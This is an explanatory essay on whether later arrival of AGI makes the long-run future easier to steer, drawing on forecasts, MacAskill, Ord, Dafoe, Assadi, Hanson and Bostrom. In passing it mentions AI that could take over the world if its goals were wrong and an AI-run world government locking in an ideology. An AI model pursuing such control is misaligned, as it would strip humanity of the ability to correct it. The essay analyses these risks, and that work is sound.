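# Does more time make the long-run outcome of AI easier to steer?

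## What "more time" means, and why variance is not steerability

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost all human work better or more cheaply than people. Many researchers in AI governance expect its arrival to shape human affairs for a very long time, because whoever holds power afterwards may be able to keep it. Forecasts of its arrival range from the next year or two to the second half of the century. If AGI comes later, or if the change it brings takes longer, does the long-run outcome become easier to steer? More time could bring more accidents and more decisions that people might influence. It could also prolong rivalry between companies and between states, leading to a result that nobody chose.

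Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, sketches one world in which AI research becomes fully automatic by the end of 2027 and another in which this happens in 2045. This milestone differs slightly from AGI, but is close enough for this comparison. In the 2027 world, one of today's leading American companies very probably builds the system, no binding international agreement covers it, and most governments and industries have adopted little AI. In the 2045 world, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, AI has long since spread through the economy, and people who work on AI safety have had about twenty more years to understand the problem. From today's standpoint, more is uncertain about the 2045 world, including who leads, but whether people can do more to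 influence it is a separate question.

### Three lengths of time

"More time" can mean any of three periods. The *time to AGI* is the number of years from now until AGI exists, and a "long timeline" is a long time to AGI. The *length of the transition* is the time from the first AI able to automate much important work to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The *length of open competition* is how long rival actors compete before some arrangement, if any, ends or restrains their competition.

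The time to AGI, the length of the transition and the duration of competition can vary independently. Research could stall for twenty years until one discovery leads to superintelligence within six months, which would be a long time to AGI and a very short transition. Or AGI could arrive in 2028, and the transition could take another fifteen years because building chip factories, power stations and robots takes time. A treaty could end competition before AGI exists, or one country could end it mid-transition by gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival can resist. Rivals could also go on competing for centuries after superintelligence.

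So an argument about one length of time need not hold for another. The claim that extra years let researchers learn more before the critical period is about the time to AGI. The claim that gradual change gives governments warning is about the transition, and twenty years of little change followed by a six-month transition would give them hardly any. The worry that rivals will abandon whatever slows them down or reduces their profit is about open competition. Early AGI might support that worry if rivals were evenly matched, but late AGI under a firm treaty would not.

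There are reasons to expect a long time to AGI and a long transition to go together. Forethought points to three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own improvement: better software, better chip designs, and more chip production. Developers will probably automate the faster loops earlier, so a late AGI is more likely to depend on chip production, which is slow. Also, if each improvement is difficult and expensive, AGI comes later and the steps after it take longer. These are only tendencies, and the length of the transition is very uncertain. On Metaculus, an online platform that pools forecasts, the median gap between a weak form of AGI and the first superintelligent AI was 28 months in late October 2026, and the middle half of the forecast ran from about eight months to nearly ten years.

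Any of the three can increase *state risk*, the danger that accumulates for as long as the world stays in a given condition. Forethought suggests that the years just before superintelligence may be such a condition, with a higher annual chance of an engineered pandemic or a war between great powers. If the chance of catastrophe were 1% a year (an invented figure), the total chance would be about 5% over five years and about 18% over twenty.

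The "time horizon" that often appears in news about AI progress is different from the "more time" discussed here. The research organisation METR defines it as the length of task, measured in a human expert's working time, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes at 80% success in May 2026. A longer time horizon usually suggests a shorter time to AGI.

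### Variance and steerability

*Variance* is the spread of possible outcomes, as seen from today. *Steerability* is how far deliberate action today can shift those outcomes in a direction the actor can foresee. Estimating variance requires only one list of possible futures with their probabilities. Estimating steerability requires at least two, one for the case where somebody acts and one for the case where nobody does, and the actor must be able to tell beforehand which way they will differ.

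An outcome can have high variance, steerability, both or neither. A fair lottery has high variance but no steerability. Someone who shakes the drum for a second longer almost certainly changes the winning number, but cannot know what the new number will be. A river running to the sea has neither, because boulders and floods alter its bends but the water still reaches the sea. A vote on a constitution has both, since different systems of government are possible until the count and every campaigner knows which result an extra vote favours. The temperature of a room with a thermostat is steerable but has low variance. It stays at twenty degrees because someone controls it, and that person could have picked eighteen.

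An observer who records only results cannot tell the river from the thermostat. How narrow or wide a forecast is therefore doesn't prove whether people can control the outcome. The lottery also shows that steerability differs from *contingency*, the dependence of a lasting outcome on events that could easily have gone otherwise. The winning number is highly contingent, but that doesn't help the ticket holder influence it. Steerability also differs from one actor to the next, since a tenant who cannot reach the thermostat's dial cannot control the temperature.

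The US would probably lead if AI arrived in 2027, but the odds would be even if it arrived in 2045. That change increases variance without giving anyone today a way to choose the leader. The extra decades of strategic understanding could increase steerability, provided that the understanding reaches decision-makers before they decide.

The word "today" in the definition also matters. A law that a parliament passes in 2026 has to survive one year to matter for an AGI that arrives in 2027, but nineteen years for one that arrives in 2045, and later governments may repeal it before then. People alive in 2044 may have excellent opportunities to steer the outcome, but someone acting now could influence it mostly through them, by training them or founding the institutions where they will work. More time can therefore increase how much people can eventually steer the outcome while reducing how much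 anyone can steer it now, and arguments about timing often conflate the two.

### Late by difficulty, late by agreement

If AGI first arrives in 2045, it may have been hard to build, or governments may have agreed to hold it back. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments agree to such a delay, and superintelligence comes in 2040 instead of 2030. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts a treaty under which governments would also hold it back. The two explanations support different inferences, even though the arrival date is the same.

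If AGI was late because it was hard to build, a slow transition is more likely, because whatever made the early steps difficult probably makes the later ones difficult too. But we learn almost nothing about the rivals from the delay, since they may have competed as fiercely as they could for the whole nineteen years.

A negotiated delay, by contrast, shows that the parties could bargain, check on each other and keep their word for years, which is direct evidence about whether they can agree on what comes next. But it doesn't show how difficult the technology is. If the agreement restrained research but not chip production, the stock of hardware would keep growing, and if the agreement then broke down, the transition could be faster than the one the parties had postponed.

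This comparison can mislead, because worlds in which governments sign and keep such an agreement are probably more cooperative to begin with. If those worlds turn out well, the extra years may be only part of the reason, and the habits that produced the agreement may be the rest. Delay can also have causes other than difficulty and agreement. For example, a war that destroyed the main chip factories would delay AGI, but it would be evidence of a less cooperative world.

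### Selection, path dependence and failures to cooperate

*Selection* is the spread of whatever traits, practices or institutions survive and multiply best, whether or not anyone wants them. It needs variants, a way of copying them, and differences in how well the copies do. Antibiotic resistance spreads this way among bacteria in hospitals, and business practices can spread this way among companies. If firms that replace their human managers with AI grow faster, other firms imitate them, and the rest shrink or close, the economy ends up with few human managers, even if every owner would have liked to keep them. Where the same traits win everywhere, selection lowers variance, as the river does. But which traits win depends on the environment, so a law that changes what is profitable can redirect selection among companies, as long as all the competitors have to obey it.

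*Path dependence* is the tendency of early events to shape later options, so that the same start can lead to different ends. The standard model is Pólya's urn, which starts with one red ball and one black ball. Each ball drawn at random is returned along with another of the same colour. The share of red settles at a different level in each run, and at the outset all levels are equally likely. After ten draws, the variance of that share across runs has already reached five sixths of its final value. Interventions also have more effect early on. One extra red ball at the start raises the expected final share of red from a half to two thirds, while one added after a hundred draws raises it by at most one percentage point. *Lock-in* is the extreme case of path dependence, in which values, rulers or institutions have become extremely hard to change. Most path-dependent outcomes are much easier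 to change than that. Sweden, for example, moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right in 1967, at some expense.

A *coordination failure* is a result that is worse for all parties than one they could have reached by acting together. *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about the *AI 2040* scenario, gives an example. In the scenario, the American government sees that it has no control over events while the race continues, but its analysts keep insisting that China would carry on with its own research if America slowed down alone. If Chinese officials reason the same way about America, both countries race, even if both would prefer that neither did. This is a coordination failure only if a better result for both was within reach. If one government expects to win the race and likes that prospect, the two have a conflict of interest, and more talks would not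 uncover a bargain that both had missed.

The *tragedy of the commons* is a coordination failure in which each party overuses something shared because most of the harm falls on others. The owner of a fishing boat keeps the full value of an extra catch but bears little of the damage to the stock. Similarly, an AI company that skips a month of safety tests gains a month's lead, while most of the harm from an accident would fall on people outside the company. More time has opposite effects here. Overfishing that a rich fishery can survive for one season may destroy it over thirty, but thirty seasons also give the fishing villages enough time to agree on quotas and find out who cheats.

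### Current forecasts

Forecasters disagree about how much time there will be, partly because they are dating different events. In late October 2026, about 1,900 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) gave a median date of 8 November 2030, and the middle half of the forecast ran from March 2028 to October 2036. The criteria, which the prediction market Manifold repeats in its copy of the question, require a single unified software system that can reliably pass a two-hour Turing test, among other things. In that test, human judges converse with the system by text, image and audio and try hard to expose it as a machine. For a less demanding "weakly general" system, the Metaculus median moved from 23 June 2028 in an earlier 2026 reading to 3 September 2027. The median for the first general system moved later, from April 2030 in February 2025 to November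 2030 in October 2026.

The Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel of AI experts a harder question. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This definition is laxer than the one at the head of this section because it leaves out physical work and lets the machine cost more than the person, but it sets a stricter standard of skill. In April and May 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If this happens, the experts' median year for it was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, said 2047. Multiplying the experts' 80% by the 50%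 chance that the median year implies gives a rough 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so the median year alone makes AGI sound nearer than the panel thinks it is.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expects AGI much sooner. It defines AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but does most of its modelling on an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder. This milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group reported slightly shorter timelines again in August 2026, and Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, gave the milestone a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

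A simple calculation shows where such dates come from. Kokotajlo estimates that AI now makes programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that the Automated Coder corresponds to a speed-up of about twenty times. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed. That is a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date in the spring of 2028. This date depends heavily on the doubling time staying at five months.

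An older version of the group's model also depended heavily on whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that this assumption alone could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The August update adds two methods that depend less on it, one based on programmers' speed and one on company revenue, and all three give similar dates. That is mildly reassuring, but the same few people chose the inputs for all three, and they concede that they may have favoured their existing views without noticing.

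The groups' dates differ partly because some reflect only technical difficulty, while others also reflect the chance of an agreed slowdown. The AI Futures Project now forecasts what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible. Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute ask what will actually happen, so an agreed slowdown would make their dates later. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five kinds of expert opinion, concludes that every group has shortened its estimates in recent years and that no forecast seems especially reliable. AGI could plausibly arrive in the late 2020s or in the 2040s.

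### Four views

People disagree about what the extra years would do. One view is that more time gives chance and choice a larger role, because elections, inventions, accidents and deliberate reforms have longer to change the course of events. Another is that more time lets competition decide the outcome, because selection and failed cooperation gradually remove whatever puts a competitor at a disadvantage, including things that nearly everyone values. A third is that a slow transition erodes human influence, because companies and governments come to need people less and so have less reason to heed them. A fourth is that a few early events may determine the outcome, in which case the years after them add little opportunity to steer it.

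## The case that more time leaves more to chance and choice

If AGI arrives in 2045 rather than at the end of 2027, Americans will have held five more presidential elections first. More years also contain more wars, inventions, changes of leader and social movements, many of which could turn out differently. Most of these events leave few traces after a generation, but some have lasting effects, as when a new state adopts a constitution. People who see such an event coming can prepare for it, for example by drafting a bill before an accident creates support for it in parliament, or by training inspectors before there is a treaty to enforce. If more time brings more of these opportunities, and prepared people can use some of them, the long-run outcome will depend more on what people choose. If people can't use them, the extra events only make the outcome harder to predict.

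### Significance, persistence and contingency

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded the effective altruism movement, assesses how much an event matters for the very long run by looking at the state of affairs it brings about. The *significance* of that state is the average value it adds while it lasts, its *persistence* is how long it lasts, and its *contingency* is high if it would otherwise have come about much later or never. Human hunters probably killed off the glyptodonts, giant relatives of the armadillo, about 12,000 years ago. Their absence is permanent, but MacAskill guesses that it was not very contingent, because if one band of hunters had spared the last of them, another would have killed them later. *Jane Eyre* is highly contingent, since nobody else would have written it if Charlotte Brontë had not.

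MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022) use these measures in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* to estimate how much of an outcome's value comes from one decision. Suppose campaigners win a safety law that does 10 units of good a year and lasts 200 years (the numbers are invented). Its significance times its persistence is 2,000 units. But if another government would have passed the same law twenty years later, the campaigners added only the first twenty years of good, which is 200 units, or a tenth of the total.

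This share can depend heavily on when AGI arrives. Say a campaign gets the law passed in 2026, when others would otherwise have passed it in 2035. If AGI arrives in 2027, the law is in force by then only because of the campaign. If AGI arrives in 2045, the campaign may make hardly any difference, because the law would have been in force by then anyway.

MacAskill thinks that values are much more contingent than technology. In Patel's *Will MacAskill*, a podcast interview, he asks listeners to imagine thousands of societies of which only one is growing. Eventually that one makes up almost the whole economy, so the technologies that make growth possible spread no matter who invents them. MacAskill guesses that the plant breeder Norman Borlaug saved tens of millions of lives, rather than the billion sometimes credited to him, because others would soon have bred similar crops. In 2022, MacAskill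 told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that he had found almost no plausible case of an accident permanently locking in a technology, and he doesn't count the QWERTY keyboard as one.

Several value systems may spread equally well yet recommend vastly different things. Confucianism was fairly obscure before it rose to prominence under China's Han dynasty, and *Short summary of What We Owe the Future* notes that it then stayed influential for more than a thousand years. Historians dispute whether the abolition of slavery was a similar accident.

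If MacAskill is right, extra decades are unlikely to change whether somebody eventually builds AGI, but they could change who controls it and what those people value. His claim about technology also allows for a delay from 2027 to 2045, which is less than two decades. He says it is hard to find inventions since the Industrial Revolution that would not have appeared within decades anyway.

### Plasticity and rigidity

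In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill claims that history tends to show "early plasticity, later rigidity", and compares it to molten glass, which people can blow into many shapes until it cools. Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, singles out this claim as contentious. One of MacAskill's examples is the American constitution, which took under four months to write and had eleven amendments in its first six years but only one in the last fifty.

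MacAskill gave Patel two reasons for thinking that the whole world is now in a plastic period. First, instant communication lets people with very different moral views argue with one another, and any of several views could still become the most popular. Second, technology may soon end this period. A world government run by AI systems would have no competitors and its leaders would never die, so its ideology could last indefinitely. MacAskill put the chance that such control arises this century at about 10%, without much confidence in the number.

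Whether a later AGI would extend the plastic period depends on what ends it. If AGI itself makes institutions rigid, each year of delay gives people another year to change them. But institutions can also become rigid without AI, as the American constitution did, and rules for AI could do the same. Governments might settle the main rules by 2030, and companies, courts and regulators would then build their work around them. In that case, much could still happen between 2030 and 2045, but there would be fewer chances to change the rules, so the first few years of a long timeline would matter more than the later ones.

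### Ord's argument for broad timelines

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord describes how circumstances would differ if "transformative AI" arrived later. He loosely defines this as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median forecast for its arrival is 2038, with an 80% interval of three to a hundred years away.

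If transformative AI arrives in 2028, Ord expects the same American president, much the same companies and the same main technologies as today. By 2035 the president will be someone nobody can now name. An investment bubble may have burst and ruined the leading AI companies. American export controls may have backfired by giving China thirteen years to build its own chip industry, or China may have invaded Taiwan and cut the West off from its biggest source of chips. Unemployment above 10% could make voters demand rules that no parliament would consider today. The main technologies may also have changed, since the transformer, the design behind today's language models, did not exist nine years before Ord wrote.

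Even forecasters who expect AGI early see a substantial chance that it will arrive later. Ord reads a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project as a 28% chance of AGI during the current presidential term, which leaves 72% for later terms. Kokotajlo's timelines have since become shorter.

Ord concludes that people should neither bet on one arrival date nor wait until the date becomes clear, because by then only crude measures will be possible. He wants governments and universities to do more to prepare for an early arrival, when the world would be least ready. But he suspects that people already working on AI risk give too little thought to later dates. He thinks they should be more open to plans that could not succeed in today's politics, less keen on plans that depend on its details, and less willing to compromise their values to please whoever runs the companies and governments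 now.

He also defends projects that take years to produce results, such as founding a research field, training students or writing a book. A book needs about five years to have an effect, and Ord gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving within that time, so the risk of being too late reduces the book's expected value by only about a fifth. But he notes that AI safety work is more neglected now than it will be later, which favours work that produces results soon. Weighing both, he guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will remain the best about half the time once they take AI timelines into account.

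This is good evidence that a later outcome is more uncertain, but weaker evidence that people can steer it. Ord attributes part of the change to "random diffusion and chaos", which nobody can steer. The argument for steering rests on the slow projects, and his examples are successes: the field of AI governance, his book *The Precipice*, and Giving What We Can, the charity pledge he launched with MacAskill, which grew to more than 10,000 members in seventeen years. A fair estimate would also count the fields and movements that failed.

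Still, some kinds of influence have little effect in a short time. MacAskill told Patel that anyone who expects history to end in ten years should not spend them promoting better values, because values change slowly. He estimated that effective altruism grows by roughly 30% a year. At that rate, a movement would be about 14 times its original size after ten years and about 146 times after nineteen, though no movement can grow that fast forever.

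Good ideas can take a long time too. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord gives an example from the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce their bomber fleets, but each needed proof that the other had done it. Somebody eventually thought of sawing the bombers in half where the other side's spy planes could see them. Ord also points out that societies have strong norms against many things they are able to do. If he is right, some of the extra events could be choices that go against financial and strategic incentives.

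### The long reflection

The most ambitious hope for extra time is the *long reflection*, a period in which humanity puts off irreversible choices until it has thought carefully about what it wants. As MacAskill described it to Patel, society would let reason, empathy and honest debate guide which values prevail before anyone took a drastic step that might make one set of values permanent. Such steps could include handing government over to AI or settling other star systems.

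The proposal requires less foresight than most plans for the far future. A supporter of the long reflection only has to believe that people will choose better after more thought, and to keep their options open until then, whereas someone who wants to establish the best possible society in 2026 has to know what that society is. In *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, a review of the book, Joshua Stein finds it strongest where MacAskill accepts how little we know about what future people will value. Later generations will probably understand more than we do, so they should inherit a society they can still change.

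Patel objected that today's values might be the result of good luck, in which case a thousand more years of change could bring humanity back towards the average. MacAskill conceded that a rerun of history would probably turn out morally worse. But he denied that moral change is a random walk, because people are somewhat responsive to good arguments, though he called this a weak force. During a long reflection, propaganda and the pursuit of power would also shape people's values, and better arguments would benefit from the extra years only if something limited those other forces.

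A long reflection needs a truce between rivals as well as time, because a country that deliberated for fifty years could lose to one that spent them building factories and armies. Somebody would have to enforce the truce, and an authority strong enough to prevent every irreversible step might be strong enough to impose its own values. MacAskill generally prefers strong treaties on a few shared problems, with countries free to differ on everything else. He cites the ban on ozone-destroying chemicals. Patel replied that the central powers of federations such as the United States and the European Union tend to grow even when a constitution limits them.

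The truce matters more than the date of AGI. If a cautious coalition controlled AGI, there could be centuries for reflection even if AGI came early, but there might be no time at all if it came late, during an arms race.

### Cluelessness

People can steer the long-run outcome only if they can tell how their actions will affect it. In "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000), the philosopher James Lenman argues that they cannot tell this for the distant future. He is arguing against consequentialism, the view that an action's consequences determine whether it is right, but the argument applies equally to steering. He imagines a bandit who raids a village in what is now southern Germany around 100 BC and, on a whim, spares a pregnant woman who turns out to be an ancestor of Adolf Hitler.

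Small acts can have effects as large as Richard's because a delay of a few seconds changes which child a couple conceives. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), describes someone who stops to help an old lady across the road. Both are then in slightly different places for the rest of the day, so they delay other people, who delay others in turn. Some of these people conceive a different child that day, and everything the child goes on to do is a consequence of the stop at the kerb. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* conclude that the foreseeable consequences of such acts are a tiny fraction of the total. On this account the far future is extremely contingent but nobody can steer it, so extra decades only add more chance.

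G. E. Moore suggested in 1903 that the effects of an action might fade with time. Greaves disagrees, because the number of people who owe their existence to an act tends to grow with each generation. She also rejects the hope that good and bad effects cancel out. If each effect adds or subtracts one unit at random, the total's typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of effects, from roughly ten units after a hundred effects to roughly a hundred units after ten thousand.

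Her own reply uses expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. Helping the old lady might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but not helping her might too, and we have no reason to think either more likely. These possibilities cancel out, so we can compare the two choices by their foreseeable effects.

This reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probabilities when the evidence favours none of them. Careless use of the principle leads to contradictions. If you know nothing about the colours of the books on a shelf, the chance that the next one is red could be one half, if the options are red and not red, or one in ten, if the options are ten different colours. Greaves thinks Lenman exaggerates the problem. Elinor Mason, in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004), accepts that we cannot prove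 the principle but argues that all practical reasoning depends on it.

Greaves's reply may show that people can still make sensible decisions, but it does not help the case for more time. If unforeseeable effects drop out of every comparison between options, nobody can aim at them. Twenty more years of accidents then make the long-run outcome more variable without making it easier to steer.

Greaves also describes a harder kind of case, which she calls complex cluelessness, where there are real reasons on both sides and indifference does not apply. Ord's remarks on export controls describe such a case. The controls may hold back Chinese AI for a few years but later strengthen the Chinese chip industry, so they could look wise if AGI arrives in 2028 and foolish if it arrives in 2035. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails,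 which would put even the old lady's case back in doubt.

Derek Shiller, in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects* (2020), challenges Lenman's picture of the world. If many events are truly random, an action leaves a huge number of futures open rather than leading to one, and the mix of possible futures is almost the same whatever the person does. Putting the three of diamonds on top of the deck before a thorough shuffle does not change anyone's chance of drawing it. Similarly, Richard's mercy may have made Hitler's birth possible without changing the chance that somebody like Hitler would appear.

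Shiller measures an action's effect by how much it changes the probabilities of broad outcomes, such as whether democracy flourishes in a country. This is close to a measure of steerability, and he argues that the effect of an ordinary act is tiny. But his argument covers routine acts, so it does not show that the shuffle would undo a constitution or the choice of goals for the first superintelligent system, since these can persist and keep pushing in the same direction.

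Joanna Burch-Brown's reply (2014), which Shiller summarises, is more useful for steering. She argues that we can know that acts of a certain type usually turn out well, even if we know nothing about the distant effects of a single act. The historical record on this is mixed. MacAskill told Patel that John Stuart Mill and other early utilitarians worried that Britain would exhaust its coal and impoverish later generations. They badly underestimated how much fossil fuel there was and people's ability to replace coal. Mill also campaigned for votes for women, a cause that still seems right today. MacAskill takes this as a hint that promoting good values is safer than acting on predictions about resources, though he calls it one data point. He also chose the example with hindsight, and many Victorians promoted values that we now find appalling.

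### Whether today's actors keep their influence

A simple model shows how much depends on being able to act repeatedly. Suppose that each year's events move the world one step towards a better or a worse outcome, with even odds, and that the steps add up. The standard deviation, which measures the spread of results, is 1 step after one year and about 4.4 after nineteen. If a group can raise the chance of a good step in one year from 50% to 55%, the expected result improves by a tenth of a step.

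| The group acts | Expected shift | Shift as a share of the spread |
|---|---|---|
| Once, result after 1 year | 0.1 steps | 10% |
| Once, result after 19 years | 0.1 steps | 2% |
| Every year for 19 years | 1.9 steps | 44% |

Extra time therefore greatly helps a group that keeps its influence and its sense of direction, but if a group acts only once, chance events in later years outweigh the effect. Few organisations keep both for long. MacAskill told Patel that companies among the 200 largest have a half-life of only ten years. If today's AI companies lost their positions at that rate, about 93% would still hold them after one year and 27% after nineteen. Universities can last much longer; Oxford and Cambridge are about 800 years old.

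An organisation can also survive but lose what made it valuable. MacAskill suspects that great foundations decline partly because exceptional founders usually have less exceptional successors. Donors who try to prevent this with strict instructions may find that the instructions no longer fit the circumstances. Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, to pay out after one hundred and two hundred years, but he tied the money to apprentices in trades such as blacksmithing, and there were few of them by the end. Looser instructions would have been easier to adapt, but they would also have let later trustees spend the money on things Franklin disliked.

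More time could also reduce the influence of the people who now warn about AI. Ord fears that by 2035 the public may regard their ideas as discredited, because so many years will have passed without the transformation they described. If AGI came soon afterwards, they might have the least say, even though they had prepared for it longest.

### Humanity's influence and a group's influence

A group can lose influence without the future becoming harder for humanity to steer. When a country doubles its electorate, each vote counts for half as much, but the voters together have as much power over the law as before. Similarly, if thousands of officials and researchers take up AI policy by 2045, today's few hundred specialists will have less influence, but governments may handle AI better. Arguments that short timelines offer "more leverage" usually concern a particular group's influence, and they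 can be correct even if humanity as a whole would do better with more time.

More time also affects who gets to steer. *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) objects that MacAskill's movement presumes to act as a partial legislator for humanity, although neither living people nor future ones have authorised it. The post accepts that he means well and proposes nothing illegal, but worries that he may promote aims that offend many people's consciences, for example on human enhancement. For anyone who shares this worry, long timelines have the advantage of letting new actors arrive, which makes it harder for one movement's mistakes to determine everyone's future.

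More actors do not automatically give humanity more control. Twenty governments and companies could each become better at getting what they want and, if their goals conflict, still end up with a result that none of them would have chosen.

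## The case that more time lets competition decide

Suppose ten governments would all rather have an officer approve every missile launch. If one of them hands the decision to software that reacts in seconds, the other nine must do the same or risk losing a war. If the chance that some government switches first is 5% a year (an invented figure) and none can safely go back, the officers have a 77% chance of keeping their role for five years but only a 36% chance of keeping it for twenty. More time helps here only if the governments use it to agree on a rule before one of them switches.

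### Military and economic selection

In a 2015 article in *Science, Technology, & Human Values*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe turns this kind of story into a general theory. The article is about technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course and shapes society more than society shapes it. Scholars mostly use the term to dismiss one another's claims, but Dafoe defends a version he calls *military-economic adaptationism*, which holds that competition for wealth and military power keeps societies on a narrow range of paths because societies that leave those paths tend to lose.

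The mechanism works only under three conditions. Competition must be severe enough that a weak society loses territory, markets or its independence. Technologies and institutions must differ in how much wealth or military power they bring. Those that bring more must spread, either because the societies that have them conquer others or because threatened neighbours copy them. Where competition is mild, people can keep the arrangements they prefer, as Japan's Tokugawa rulers could while no foreign navy threatened them.

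If the theory is right, societies with different religions and laws should come to resemble one another in whatever affects their power, but can stay different in everything else. Two rival countries might end up with nearly identical jet engines and very different cooking. A leader who gives up a powerful technology on principle should have little effect on whether the world uses it, since rivals gain by keeping it. So even with many people making decisions, the world could still be hard to steer in the matters that affect power most.

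The people making those decisions may have real choices. Thomas Misa, a historian of technology, found that studies of a single workshop, company or invention usually show people choosing between designs, while studies of whole societies over long periods usually present technology as the driving force. Dafoe argues that both kinds of study can be right at their own scale. For example, the biographer of an artillery officer will find fierce arguments about which gun to buy, even though a historian of the last five centuries will find that every great power bought guns.

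Dafoe also claims that economic and military selection works over longer periods than social choice does. A parliament can ban a technology quickly, but the ban may take decades to weaken the country noticeably, and it may be decades more before a rival can exploit the weakness. Someone who studied only the first ten years would see a society successfully choosing its technology. On this account, a longer period of open competition gives people more decisions to make, but it also gives selection time to undo the decisions that reduce a country's power.

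Misa's pattern is weaker evidence for selection than it seems. An author who covers five centuries in one book has to leave out abandoned designs and close votes, and those omissions may make events look inevitable. To confirm Dafoe's explanation, a historian would have to show that societies that chose differently lost wealth or power as a result.

Dafoe restricts the theory to places and periods of severe competition. He also accepts that law can set the terms of economic competition, as when fines for dumping waste give cleaner companies the advantage. Governments have no comparable authority over them, so military competition is harder to redirect.

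### Two routes to a future nobody chose

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi asks whether competition could determine the entire long-run future. He calls the result an *evolutionary future*, one in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The term excludes compromises that leave every party half satisfied, because the parties could have reached them by bargaining. It also excludes elections and markets that people set up on purpose. His main historical example is the spread of farming, which displaced hunter-gatherers from their land even though it left early farmers worse fed and more diseased.

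An evolutionary future could still be good, since Assadi's definition doesn't require it to be good or bad. In the bad case, which Dafoe calls *value erosion*, competition permanently and drastically reduces the future's worth. Assadi thinks this is plausible because the traits that win a competition may overlap a lot with the traits that make a future good, but it would be odd if they matched perfectly.

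Assadi describes two routes to such a future. In the first, technology eventually stops advancing, and the practices that win at that point stay dominant indefinitely because no later invention changes what is advantageous. In the second, competition changes what the competitors value. Humanity might later gain the power to choose its future, but competition would already have altered the goals of whoever made the choice.

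The second route makes delay more dangerous. People in a stable equilibrium they dislike can keep looking for a way out, and an agreement signed in 2100 might still provide one. If their values have changed as well, there may be nobody who wants to sign it.

Digital minds could take the second route quickly because they could copy and modify themselves. Assadi suggests that competition for work might give them greater concentration, more enjoyment of their jobs or more fear of performing badly. Traits with no use would shrink, as whales' legs did. Fear could spread without any employer wanting it, as long as fearful workers got more done and so left more copies.

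### Hanson, Bostrom and Alexander

The economist Robin Hanson has worked on this problem since the 1990s, when he modelled a race to colonise space in which settlers who spend resources on anything except further expansion gradually lose ground to settlers who don't. His blog post *On Evolved Values* (2021) applies the same reasoning to values in general. Suppose you are making the colour purple more common, but purple does nothing to help the rest of your way of life spread, and your way of life is spreading more slowly than its rivals. You are still losing the evolutionary game, and once your way of life has shrunk enough, purple will decline too. People may decide that they don't mind losing, but then their tendencies will make up a falling share of future behaviour.

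A stable set of customs might protect values that do not help their holders multiply, for instance by rewarding generous people with status. Hanson doubts this can last. *On Evolved Values* warns that the conditions that keep such customs stable may be hard to maintain over long periods, and that the customs could drift towards protecting other values.

A community can keep growing while its share of the population shrinks. If it grows by 1% a year and its neighbours by 2%, its share tends towards zero, but its membership doubles about every seventy years. Hanson's conclusion about shares is therefore alarming mainly if the neighbours can outvote the slower community, conquer it or use up something that both need.

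In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that scarcity could return quickly. He also disputes the belief that evolution will go on producing better forms of life because it has done so until now. He points out that observers can only live on planets where evolution produced them. If life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it arose, observers on the rest would still look back on a long record of success. So our own record is poor evidence that evolution tends to turn out well.

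He then describes two ways society could become richer and more complex but lose what makes it worthwhile. In the first, people copy their minds into computers and start to outsource their mental abilities to specialised programs. One program does the arithmetic, another handles language, and a third manages a person's goals. More efficient rivals outcompete copies that insist on doing everything themselves. The economy might eventually consist of specialised modules, none of them conscious, leaving nobody to enjoy its wealth. In the second, the workers remain conscious but do nothing except dull, intense work, because jokes, friendship, music and games no longer help anyone compete.

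Bostrom says people today can afford such pleasures partly because their desires don't lead them to have as many descendants as their environment allows. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to every sperm bank that would take him, but hardly any man does. Most people in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support, so income per person has risen. But some groups do favour large families. The Hutterites, a religious community that rejects birth control, averaged nine children per woman. Bostrom expects that the desire for more children would spread if society and technology stood still.

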